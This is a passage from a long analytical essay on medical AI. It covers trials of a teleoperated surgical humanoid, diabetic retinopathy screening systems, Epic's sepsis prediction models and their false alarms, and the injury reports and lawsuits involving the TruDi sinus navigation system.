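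The estimate became inaccurate as the pig's breathing moved the body wall and the robot's base drifted slightly. When the error grew too large, the team held the instruments still, recalibrated and checked the system before going on. They had to set up or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four in the second. Some parts also overheated.

In bench tests, the robot's movement lagged the surgeon's hand by about 156 milliseconds, just over the 150 milliseconds considered desirable in earlier studies. The instrument tip followed a straight line to within about 1.3 mm, but on a circle 80 mm across its typical error was about 10 mm, compared with roughly 1 mm for surgical robots on the market. A surgeon who can see the tip can correct such an error, but the correction takes attention and the delay makes it late.

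Thirteen surgeons also tried a standard training exercise, moving six pegs across a board and back. They averaged 118 seconds with a da Vinci Xi, 560 with the humanoid and 878 with hand-held wristed instruments. The humanoid's lead over the hand-held instruments is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the surgeons were very slow with those instruments and many keyhole surgeons normally use simpler tools.

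Neither pig operation had to be converted to conventional surgery. In the second, some bile leaked and the liver bled a little, and the team controlled both. Excluding interruptions, the surgeon actively operated the robot for 56 minutes in the first case and 32 in the second. The same surgeon operated on both pigs, and two cases are too few to tell how much of the improvement came from practice.

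A teleoperated operation reported in September, using different equipment, was interrupted more abruptly. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), a veterinarian with 18 minutes of simulator practice performed part of a gallbladder removal on one pig. During the 32.5 minutes of robotic work, the system stopped receiving updates on the state of the arms for 3.7 minutes, and someone had to restart the software. The paper left this interval out of its analysis of the movements, which is reasonable for measuring how well the arms followed the controls, but a hospital would want to know about the interruption first.

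Press coverage made the humanoids sound more independent than they were. New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery* reported that two humanoids finished one operation "solo". According to Liang and colleagues, a second humanoid briefly held the camera and pulled back tissue in the first case, but a human assistant did most of this work in both cases. Surgeons made the openings in the pigs' abdomens and closed off the gallbladder's duct and artery with hand-held tools, because no clip applier fitted the robot.

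The four team members who answered a survey gave the system an average of 2.5 out of 5 for clinical readiness. They said the surgeon had to be extra vigilant because of its limited reach and strength. Gloves covered the robot's arms in place of a proper sterile covering, and it had a harness as a precaution.

The researchers want such robots to bring surgery to places that lack surgeons. Their trial had a senior surgeon at the console, another experienced surgeon at the bedside, and engineers to reposition the robot. A rural clinic might replace the surgeon at the console with a remote connection, which would probably add to the delay. The clinic would still need someone in the room able to finish the operation if the robot failed.

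## AI for screening and early warning in clinics and wards, 2016–2026

Engineers wrote the rules by which da Vinci scales and filters a surgeon's hand movements. After 2016, clinics and hospitals increasingly used software made by machine learning. Instead of writing rules, developers give a program thousands of examples, such as eye photographs that specialists have already graded, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the specialists' grades. The finished program is called a model.

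Screening and warning models sort people into those who need a doctor's attention and those who apparently don't. They have no physical contact with patients, but they do harm when they put a sick person in the wrong group or when their false alarms take staff time away from other patients.

A model's accuracy depends partly on where it is measured. A model trained on photographs taken with good cameras in dark rooms may do badly with pictures from a bright clinic. The usual warning signs may mean less in a hospital whose patients are sicker than those in the training data. Most models produce a score, so someone also has to choose the threshold above which a patient is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, but usually lowers specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag.

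Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a flag is less likely to be correct in places where the disease is rarer. If 240 of 1,000 people have the disease, a test with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity correctly flags 216 people and wrongly flags 76. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, is 74 percent. If only 70 of the 1,000 have the disease, the test correctly flags 63 and wrongly flags 93, and its positive predictive value drops to 40 percent.

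### IDx-DR, a diagnosis without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but doctors can treat it well if they find it early. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). IDx, a company in Iowa, built a system called IDx-DR that could do the examination in an ordinary doctor's office.

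In the trial, it worked as follows:

1. A member of staff took two photographs of each eye.
2. One program checked the focus, color, exposure and area of the retina in view. Within seconds it accepted the pictures or indicated what was wrong with them.
3. After three failed attempts, the staff widened the patient's pupils with eye drops, which could take up to half an hour, and had three more attempts.
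4. If the program accepted all four pictures, a second program searched them for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combined what it found into one answer.
5. The answer was that the system had detected more than mild retinopathy, or that it had not. If the pictures never passed the check, the output was "insufficient quality".

No specialist looks at the photographs, so the diagnosis is autonomous in the sense used for robots, although any treatment still depends on a doctor. A patient with a positive result goes to an eye specialist, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit and some worry. A missed case is more serious because the patient may wait another year for the next test.

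The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices in the United States in 2017. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and a reading center in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's answers. For the 819 people with both results, the comparison was:

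| | Reading center found more than mild disease | Reading center did not |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR flagged | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR did not flag | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2 percent and specificity 90.7 percent. The system flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so nearly all the people it missed had milder disease. The FDA authorised the system in April 2018, the first time it had allowed AI in any field of medicine to give a diagnosis without a clinician reading the images.

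This is a strong trial by the standards of medical AI. IDx, which Abràmoff had founded, paid for it, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the end. The paper oversells one result by describing the sensitivity as exceeding a goal of 85 percent, when the statistical test was only of whether it exceeded 75 percent. The confidence interval ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure could be below 85. Forty people also had no complete grading from the reading center, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent.

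The main comparison left out 73 people because either the grading or the software's answer was missing. Nearly half of them had cloudy lenses or lenses that could not be graded, compared with a tenth of the others. Black participants made up 47 percent of this group and 28 percent of the rest. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of the two percentages suggests that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

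An almost identical version had reached 97 percent sensitivity in a laboratory test published in 2016. Part of the drop to 87 percent probably came from beginners taking the photographs. But the laboratory test had also been easier, because the human graders saw only the flat pictures the software saw and could not count disease that was not visible in them. In the Netherlands, sensitivity also depended on the grading standard, ranging from 79 to 91 percent, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review of such systems.

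IDx-DR's task is narrow. The authorisation covers adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and the trial excluded anyone with lasting blurred vision or floaters. The system does not look for other eye diseases. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag 6 of them. A patient told that the system found nothing may easily assume their eyes are healthy, so the clinic needs to explain what the test covers.

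The system is now called LumineticsCore. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that, according to the manufacturer, more than 1,000 clinics use it, and that the company contractually accepts liability for the diagnosis.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60 percent of those patients every year. Nurses at clinics photographed patients' retinas and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied eleven of these clinics where Google had introduced a model that could read the images on the spot. They observed and interviewed nurses, while a parallel study measured the model's accuracy.

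Under the old system, nurses emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks, and the answers usually took another week or two. Many nurses could recognise an abnormal eye but not grade it. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one told Beede and colleagues. Some hoped to learn from the model, and others hoped its results would support them against doctors who dismissed their readings.

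The model could in principle give an answer within ten minutes, but it rejected more than a fifth of the images, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a quality threshold, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. When the model rejected an image, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not take time off work. Nurses retook pictures or tried to edit them until the model would accept them, which sometimes wasted time.

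The clinics also had to send each picture over the internet to Google's model. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* put the upload time at 60 to 90 seconds per image. One nurse described patients who had waited since six in the morning, and a clinic that could screen only ten people in its first two hours.

The nurses were especially frustrated when a rejected picture looked healthy to them. They may often have been right, but in the IDx-DR trial, 10 of the 33 people whose pictures never passed the quality check had more than mild disease, a slightly higher share than among the other participants. A blurred picture is therefore no evidence of a healthy eye, and if a model graded it anyway, a sick person could be sent home.

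The two systems are better compared by what happened after they rejected an image. In the IDx-DR trial, 35 percent of participants needed at least one retry and 24 percent needed eye drops, but only 4 percent ended without a result. The American clinics had time to try again while the patient was still there. Thai nurses, with patients queuing since dawn, could not spend half an hour on each difficult eye, so under the same kind of safeguard, patients whose images were rejected had to travel to another town.

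*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that Google's model was 94.7 percent accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients in the Thai national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Retinal specialists checked every image as a precaution, so the study did not test the model without human review. The results also show that the next queue would form at referral, since almost a third of the patients needed one because of disease, poor vision or unreadable images. If Thailand met its 60 percent screening goal and the same proportion needed referral, there would be about 850,000 referrals a year, or more than 4,000 for every retinal specialist, though other eye doctors could see some of these patients.

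Beede and her colleagues saw benefits too. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Beede called her "unstoppable" with the tool. After the study, Google's team began working with local staff on new routines, including training nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases. The team also considered adjusting the model to handle imperfect pictures. Pennic (2024) reported in *Google Research Expands AI-Powered Diabetic Retinopathy Screening to India and Thailand* that the company was extending the programme.

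Poor photographs remain a problem elsewhere. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 overview in Retinal Physician, reports that 8 to 39 percent of images were rejected in Thailand, which suggests that rates varied widely around the average. In the United States, Temple University found it hard to get usable pictures in its primary care clinics. Jennifer Lim, a retina specialist in Chicago who commented on the results, told The Hospitalist that photographers need continued monitoring as well as initial training.

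The best argument for giving patients an immediate result comes from ACCESS, a randomised trial. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that an autonomous system in the trial raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100 percent. Patients who get a result before leaving the office have no separate screening appointment to miss. The result shows that more patients completed screening, not that more kept their sight, and those who test positive still have to see a specialist.

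### The Epic sepsis model and its false alarms

A warning model on a hospital ward monitors every patient continuously, whereas a retinal test happens once a year. Sepsis is hard to catch because its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes. Delay in giving antibiotics can be fatal. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, built a model that calculated a sepsis score for each patient from the record, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

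*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's documents reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the model reached 0.63 at Michigan.

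Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* lists 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33 percent and a specificity of 83 percent at the hospital's chosen threshold. Those numbers are enough to work out what the staff faced:

- stays with sepsis that the model flagged: 2,552 × 0.33, or about 842
- stays with sepsis that it missed: 2,552 − 842, or about 1,710
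- stays without sepsis that it flagged anyway: 35,903 × 0.17, or about 6,104
- positive predictive value: 842 ÷ (842 + 6,104), or about 12 percent

The specificity was 83 percent, but patients without sepsis outnumbered those with it 14 to 1, so false alarms far outnumbered correct warnings. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and two-thirds of the patients with sepsis would not have been flagged at all. A lower threshold would have caught more of the missed cases but also produced more false alarms.

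Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals record for payment. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but thought its definition was too imprecise to help doctors or patients. He was probably right, because a billing code does not reliably show when the patient became ill, and a warning is useful only if it comes before then.

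The model had another weakness that a single accuracy figure could hide. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise because of what the doctor had done. A warning that mostly reflects what doctors already suspect is of little use to a hospital. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases overall, but in 63 percent when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53 percent when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. If these figures measure how often the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it, as seems likely, 53 percent is barely better than chance.

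Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the model's alerts in 2023, according to the same commentary. Nurses and doctors call this alert fatigue, and it resembles the habituation of the Therac-25 operators. If seven of every eight warnings are false, a busy nurse can reasonably get used to ignoring them, but this endangers the patient whose warning is real. Telling staff to pay more attention is unlikely to help much unless the proportion of false warnings falls.

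### TREWS and the part played by confirmation

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) to detect sepsis. They trained it on five years of records from three hospitals and tried to account for other illnesses that can look like sepsis. After feedback from clinicians, the researchers made the version in use wait for a sign that an organ was failing before it raised an alert. They gave up some warning time in the hope of fewer false alarms.

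Each TREWS alert prompted the clinician to open a page, consider the patient and record whether sepsis was present. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports on 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals. TREWS raised 31,591 alerts, and clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89 percent of them, 73 percent within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated. TREWS's sensitivity was 82 percent.

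This was much better than the Epic model's record at Michigan, but the numbers are not strictly comparable. Wong and colleagues applied a fixed definition to the records afterward, while the 38 percent counts clinicians' own judgments after they had seen the alert. Some may have confirmed sepsis because of the alert, and later experiments directly tested how well clinicians catch wrong advice. The rate of evaluation is more convincing, since staff answered nearly nine in ten alerts and so evidently found them worth answering.

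The Johns Hopkins team then studied whether quick confirmation of alerts was associated with better survival. Of the 590,736 patients TREWS monitored, the team focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were 18.7 percent less likely, in relative terms, to die in hospital than the others.

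The TREWS study compared patients whose alerts received a quick response with those whose alerts received a slow response or none. Every patient had an alert, so the study did not compare hospitals with and without TREWS. TREWS may have saved lives, but this comparison does not establish that it did. Clinicians also decided which alerts to confirm quickly, and a late response may have meant that the team was overwhelmed, which is bad for patients with or without the software.

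An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that the alert does nothing at all, and that 10 percent of sepsis patients die on well-staffed wards and 15 percent on overstretched ones:

| | Patients | Confirmed quickly | Deaths among them | Not confirmed quickly | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed wards | 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Overstretched wards | 1,000 | 300 | 45 | 700 | 105 |
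| Total | 2,000 | 1,200 | 135 (11.3%) | 800 | 115 (14.4%) |

Quick confirmation appears to lower the death rate by about 22 percent, even though it saved nobody. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and how they presented, and one of them, Roy Adams, told Freethink that they had tried to control for as many factors as possible. But they could adjust only for what had been measured, and it is hard to tell from a patient's record how much pressure a ward was under. A trial would randomly assign the alerts to wards or patients, so that both groups would include busy and quiet wards. The TREWS study did not assign patients to groups, although the 2026 commentary calls it a trial.

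*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of eleven studies, describes a trial at a single center in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to an AI sepsis alert or usual care. With the alert, 68 percent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 percent without it. This is better evidence that an alert changes what staff do than anything in the TREWS papers. The figures on antibiotic timing do not establish that deaths fell, although earlier antibiotics could plausibly reduce them.

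Pooled results probably overstate the benefit of sepsis alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19 percent lower risk of death with alerts. Much research on such programmes compares a hospital before and after it installed one. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, found 36 such studies of sepsis prediction and recognition that had no separate comparison group. A hospital that installs an alert usually trains its staff at the same time. It may also start to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among patients with sepsis even if the same number of people die.

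### Epic's second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It replaced the old statistical formula with a large set of decision trees, and each hospital could tune it on data from its own past patients. Epic also set out to fix the problems outside researchers had found. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

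Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, after each had tuned it locally. It beat the original at all four. They compared the sites at whatever threshold caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
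|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60 percent of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to check for each case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The thresholds are the most useful result for another hospital. If Michigan had copied Emory's score of 37, it would have missed many of the patients it caught at 14, even though both ran Epic's second version. Michigan and Oregon treat more complicated patients, and more of their patients developed sepsis after admission, which seems harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival at the emergency department.

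The last row of the table makes the 60 percent look too good. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on first-hour scores for patients who have no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. The study therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30 percent of the cases, so the model gave a usable early warning for only about 42 percent of all sepsis cases there (60 percent of the remaining 70 percent).

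The accuracy may also be slightly inflated because the definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient then counts as a case the model predicted. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests the inflation was small. The study was not designed to measure whether fewer patients died.

The model calculates a score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays ten days has about 960 of them. Studies often judge the model by each patient's highest score, which gives it many chances to be right. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a June 2026 preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, evaluated the second version on 31,951 hospital stays, both by highest score and by counting each score separately. The AUC was 0.86 by highest score but 0.62 when each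 score counted separately, and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5 to 4 percent. The highest-score figures are more relevant if a hospital uses the model to list patients to watch during their stay, while the separate-score figures are closer to the experience of a nurse who has to decide what to do about an alert now.

### Choosing a threshold and testing it locally

A low threshold makes sense where someone can easily check each flag. In England, software called EyeArt caught 95.7 percent of the retinopathy that needed referral across 30,405 screening episodes, but it also flagged nearly half the people who did not need referral. That false-alarm rate would be unworkable for a sepsis alarm, but in a programme where human graders look at the flagged pictures anyway, the software can still roughly halve their work. Scotland also uses software to remove the normal pictures, and people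 grade the rest.

On a ward, checking an alert takes a nurse or doctor away from other patients, so who receives the alert matters nearly as much as the threshold for sending it. Wong and colleagues suggest that a bedside nurse or a short team meeting could sort true warnings from false ones. They also cite a randomised project in an emergency department that sent warnings to pharmacists as well as doctors, a sensible choice because pharmacists help get antibiotics to the patient. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first would substantially reduce their number, but the remaining alerts would be no more accurate, and a patient could get worse during that time.

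IDx-DR and the second Epic model handle missing information differently. IDx-DR reports "insufficient quality", so the clinic knows it has no diagnosis. A sepsis model without a reliable score in the first hour may raise no alert, so on a busy ward the patient looks the same as one who is doing well. Hospitals could avoid this confusion by showing that the score is not yet available and relying on ordinary nursing checks until it is.

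Local testing takes little effort compared with the harm it can prevent. A hospital can run a model silently for a few months and count how many patients it would have flagged correctly at each threshold. Because nobody sees the alerts, they cannot change the diagnoses used to judge them. The four health systems could not do this with Epic's second version because they already depended on the first for patient care and had to switch directly. A hospital buying its first model does not face this constraint. A retinal system should be tested in the room where it will be used, with the usual nurse, camera and internet connection, because the Thai clinics' worst problems would not have shown up in a collection of stored photographs.

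## AI guidance during operations and the injury reports, 2021–2026

During an operation, a surgeon may act within seconds on software that shows where an instrument is or which tissue is safe to cut, whereas a doctor who receives a sepsis alert usually has time to examine the patient. In 2021, the maker of a navigation system for sinus surgery added machine learning to it. Over the next four years, the FDA received many more reports of malfunctions and injuries involving the system than before, but nobody has established whether the AI caused any of them.

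### How surgical navigation works

The sinuses are air-filled spaces in the skull, close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. In places, the bone separating the sinuses from these structures is less than a millimetre thick. The surgeon works through the nostrils with a thin camera and sees the surface of the tissue but not what lies behind it. A navigation system shows the position of the instrument's tip on a scan made before the operation.

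The TruDi system tracks the instrument magnetically, as the FDA described when it cleared the second version in January 2020. ENTtoday's *Here Are Some New Advances in Sinus Navigation Systems* (2022) explains how software can match a scan to the patient's face. Together the steps are:

1. Software builds a three-dimensional model of the head from a CT scan.
2. The surgeon traces the patient's face with a tracked probe, and the software lines up those contours with the same contours on the scan. Engineers call this registration.
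3. A pad gives off a weak magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip. The computer uses this to calculate the tip's position ten times a second.
4. A tracker fixed to the forehead lets the system correct for movements of the head.
5. The screen shows the tip as an icon on the scan.

Registration can look accurate on the face and still be wrong where the surgeon is working. If the match is rotated by one degree about a point on the face, the icon will be about 1.4 mm off at a depth of 80 mm, enough to put it on the wrong side of thin bone. The forehead tracker can also slip, and metal near the head can distort the magnetic field. In each case, the screen may still show a sharp icon in a believable place. Surgeons can check by touching a landmark they recognise through the camera and seeing whether the icon appears at that landmark.

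TruDi's accuracy specification is 2 mm, measured as a root mean square, an average that gives extra weight to large errors. If a system only just met this specification, and its errors followed a bell curve and were equally likely in every direction, it would be off by more than 2 mm about 39 percent of the time and by more than 4 mm about 0.7 percent of the time. TruDi did better in tests that simulated a whole procedure, including registration. The second version's error was 1.1 mm, compared with 0.63 mm for Acclarent's earlier system.

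### What machine learning added

Acclarent (2021), then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced two features for TruDi on September 30, 2021. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the CT scan, and the system alerts the surgeon when a tracked instrument comes near one. TruPath draws the shortest route between two points that does not cross bone. The company presented the features as a way to simplify planning and give surgeons feedback as they worked. In the announcement, a surgeon who was a paid consultant to the company said the technology could help his colleagues avoid unintended harm.

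TruSeg's alert is a weaker safeguard than Mako's protected zone, because TruDi can only warn the surgeon, who has to stop the instrument. The alert depends just as much on the match between the scan and the patient. If the icon is 3 mm from the tip's true position, the alert will come 3 mm too early or too late, even if the software has labelled every structure perfectly.

TruDi calculates the instrument's position using magnetic tracking and registration, both of which it had before 2021. Neither feature, as Acclarent described it, performs this calculation. The same announcement warned that inaccurate navigation could injure the eye sockets or the central nervous system. Any such system carries this risk, with or without AI.

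The FDA cleared a third version in July 2023 without requiring data from patients. Testers compared the displayed positions with those of a highly accurate robot, and the error in the simulated procedure was 1.2 mm, nearly the same as before. These tests are decent evidence that tracking had not worsened under good conditions, but they do not show how often TruSeg labels a structure correctly.

The public summary of that clearance does not mention machine learning. It compares the third version directly with the one cleared in January 2020, and its list of changes includes manual editing of the labels and a three-dimensional view of the path. A manufacturer can sometimes change its software without a new clearance if it judges that the change could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That may have happened in 2021, but the two summaries do not establish it. Manual editing is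 a welcome addition because a surgeon who spots a wrong label needs a way to correct it.

### The injury reports and lawsuits

In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* compared reports to the FDA about TruDi before and after the change. The agency had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the change, and it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. According to these reports, which are unconfirmed, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

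Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had shown surgeons the wrong locations for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. In another case a surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, and both sued in Texas.

In June 2022, the first patient, Erin Ralph, had a sinuplasty, in which a surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. She claims in her lawsuit that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he had no idea he was near the artery. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell, according to a fundraising appeal, and more than a year afterwards she still had trouble walking and using her left arm. The second patient, Donna Fernihough, had the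 same operation in May 2023 and suffered a stroke that day.

Fernihough's suit is more specific about AI. It alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool, that the surgeon had warned the company about unresolved problems, and that the company accepted a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of the technology. Reuters could not verify these claims, because a court order protects the supporting material.

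The 80 percent figure, if genuine, could mean that TruSeg failed to label one structure in five, which would make its alerts dangerously unreliable. It could also mean that TruSeg's outlines covered 80 percent of a structure, since engineers grade this kind of software by coverage too. An eyeball is about 24 mm across, so an outline that was slightly too small all round and covered 80 percent of the eyeball's volume would be less than 1 mm out at the edge. That error would be modest compared with the 2 mm specification for tracking.

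The same surgeon performed both operations. Two strokes in one surgeon's practice are weaker evidence against a device than two in unconnected hospitals, because the operations may have shared much besides the device. The surgeon had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. His account may be biased for or against the device, since he had ties to the company and also has his own position to protect in the litigation.

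Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, which were ongoing when Reuters reported on them. The company says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. The 2020 clearance partly supports this, since it lists Biosense Webster in Israel, another Johnson & Johnson company, as the manufacturer and Acclarent as the distributor.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong, and that there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system, its AI and any alleged injury. A report does not establish a cause, but many of these reports go further than Integra said and describe a particular fault, a wrong position on the screen. Integra's claim about the lack of credible evidence offers limited reassurance, because the best evidence would be in the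 system's own records and the companies' complaint files, which outsiders mostly cannot see.

### Why reports might have increased

If the AI contributed to the injuries, it probably did not do so by moving the icon. It could have left an artery unlabelled, so that no alert sounded and the surgeon took the silence as reassurance. A neat path on the screen might also have led surgeons to trust the display more than before. Or the software update that added the new features could have introduced an ordinary bug in registration or tracking. The plaintiffs would then be right that the product was safer before the update, but machine learning would not be the reason.

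Several explanations could be true at once, and each would leave different traces:

| Possible reason for more reports | What we would expect to find | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons used TruDi more | The same number of reports per operation | Number of operations each month |
| Surgeons used it in riskier operations | More injuries overall, but the same rate within each type of operation | Type of operation for every use |
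| People reported more of what went wrong | A jump in minor malfunctions, or in reports filed long after the event | Dates of events and reports, and the complaint files |
| Tracking or registration had a fault | A wrong position even with the AI features turned off | Stored positions, registration results and software versions |
| The AI features had a fault | More injuries when the features were on, and wrong labels on the patients' scans | Records of which features were on, and a new check of the scans |

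The second explanation has received too little attention. The FDA's 2020 clearance extended TruDi from sinus operations to surgery at the base of the skull, where a small mistake can reach the brain. The extension came 20 months before the AI was introduced, but hospitals may have adopted it gradually, so many of the riskier operations may have taken place after the AI arrived.

Reporting habits may also have changed for reasons besides the lawsuits. Integra may handle complaints differently from Johnson & Johnson. Surgeons who know that a product contains AI may be quicker to blame it for an odd reading that they would once have attributed to a loose tracker.

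Researchers could use public records to compare the number of reports for TruDi and competing systems over the same years, because the FDA files sinus navigation systems under a shared product code. If reports for the competing systems rose just as steeply, the causes probably affected the whole field. If only TruDi's rose, the cause would more likely be specific to TruDi, though it might still be its sales. A better comparison would be between hospitals that had installed the new software and hospitals still using the old version in the same months, but the manufacturer would have to release its installation records.

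### How the number of operations changes the conclusion

Surgeons performed the first TruDi operations on April 16, 2018, according to Hearing Review's *Acclarent Launches TruDi 3D Navigation System*. The period before the AI therefore lasted about 41 months and the period after it about 50, so the extra months explain very little of the increase from 8 reports to 100.

The number of operations in each period isn't public. Suppose that there were 10,000 before the change, which would mean 8 reports and 1 injury per 10,000. The later rates would then depend on how much use had grown:

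| Operations after the change | Reports per 10,000 | Compared with before | Injuries per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 50 | 6.3 times as high | 5 |
| 39,000 | 26 | 3.2 times as high | 2.6 |
| 125,000 | 8 | The same | 0.8 |
| 250,000 | 4 | Half | 0.4 |

Depending on how much the use of TruDi grew, the same 100 reports could mean that reported problems per use rose sixfold or fell by half. Use would have to be 12.5 times as high in the second period to account for all the extra reports.

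The row for 39,000 operations is a rough guess at ordinary growth. If use grew linearly from zero at the launch, the second period would have had about 3.9 times as many operations as the first, and reports per operation would still have tripled. Growth could have been faster, particularly since hospitals postponed many operations during the pandemic in 2020, but only much faster growth would explain the whole rise.

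The injuries are harder to interpret because there was only one before the change. If use grew 3.9-fold and the risk of each operation stayed the same, there would be about a 30 percent chance of at least 10 of the 11 injuries falling in the later period. Chance is a very poor explanation for the rise in all reports, because there are more of them, but that total is also the most affected by people's willingness to file reports.

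I therefore think the reports justify an investigation of TruDi but do not support the claim that AI made it more dangerous. If there was a fault, most of the reports suggest it was more likely in tracking or registration than in the labelling of the scan. A count of operations and the records from the ten injuries would probably be enough to change my view in either direction.

### Recalls and reports for other AI devices

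TruDi is one of many AI devices that have been the subject of reports. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of 1,357 AI devices. At least 115 of those reports, or about 8 percent, mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming.

The true number of software problems could be higher than 115, because a surgeon who sees an instrument in the wrong place may report a wrong position without using the word "software". It could also be lower, because many of these products are large machines with a small AI feature, and a report of a frozen screen on an MRI scanner may have nothing to do with the AI.

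According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the list is not comprehensive, and the agency finds products for it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries or classifications. The list omits TruDi's 2023 clearance, whose summary has no such terms, but includes a competing sinus navigation system from Brainlab. A count of reports based on the list can therefore miss those about a product that its maker advertises as AI.

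At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implantable heart monitors, which use AI to sort heart rhythms, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None of the reports mentioned an injury. Medtronic reviewed them all and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to the way data were displayed and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some incidents, which sounds like use error. The causes remain partly unclear because Medtronic declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

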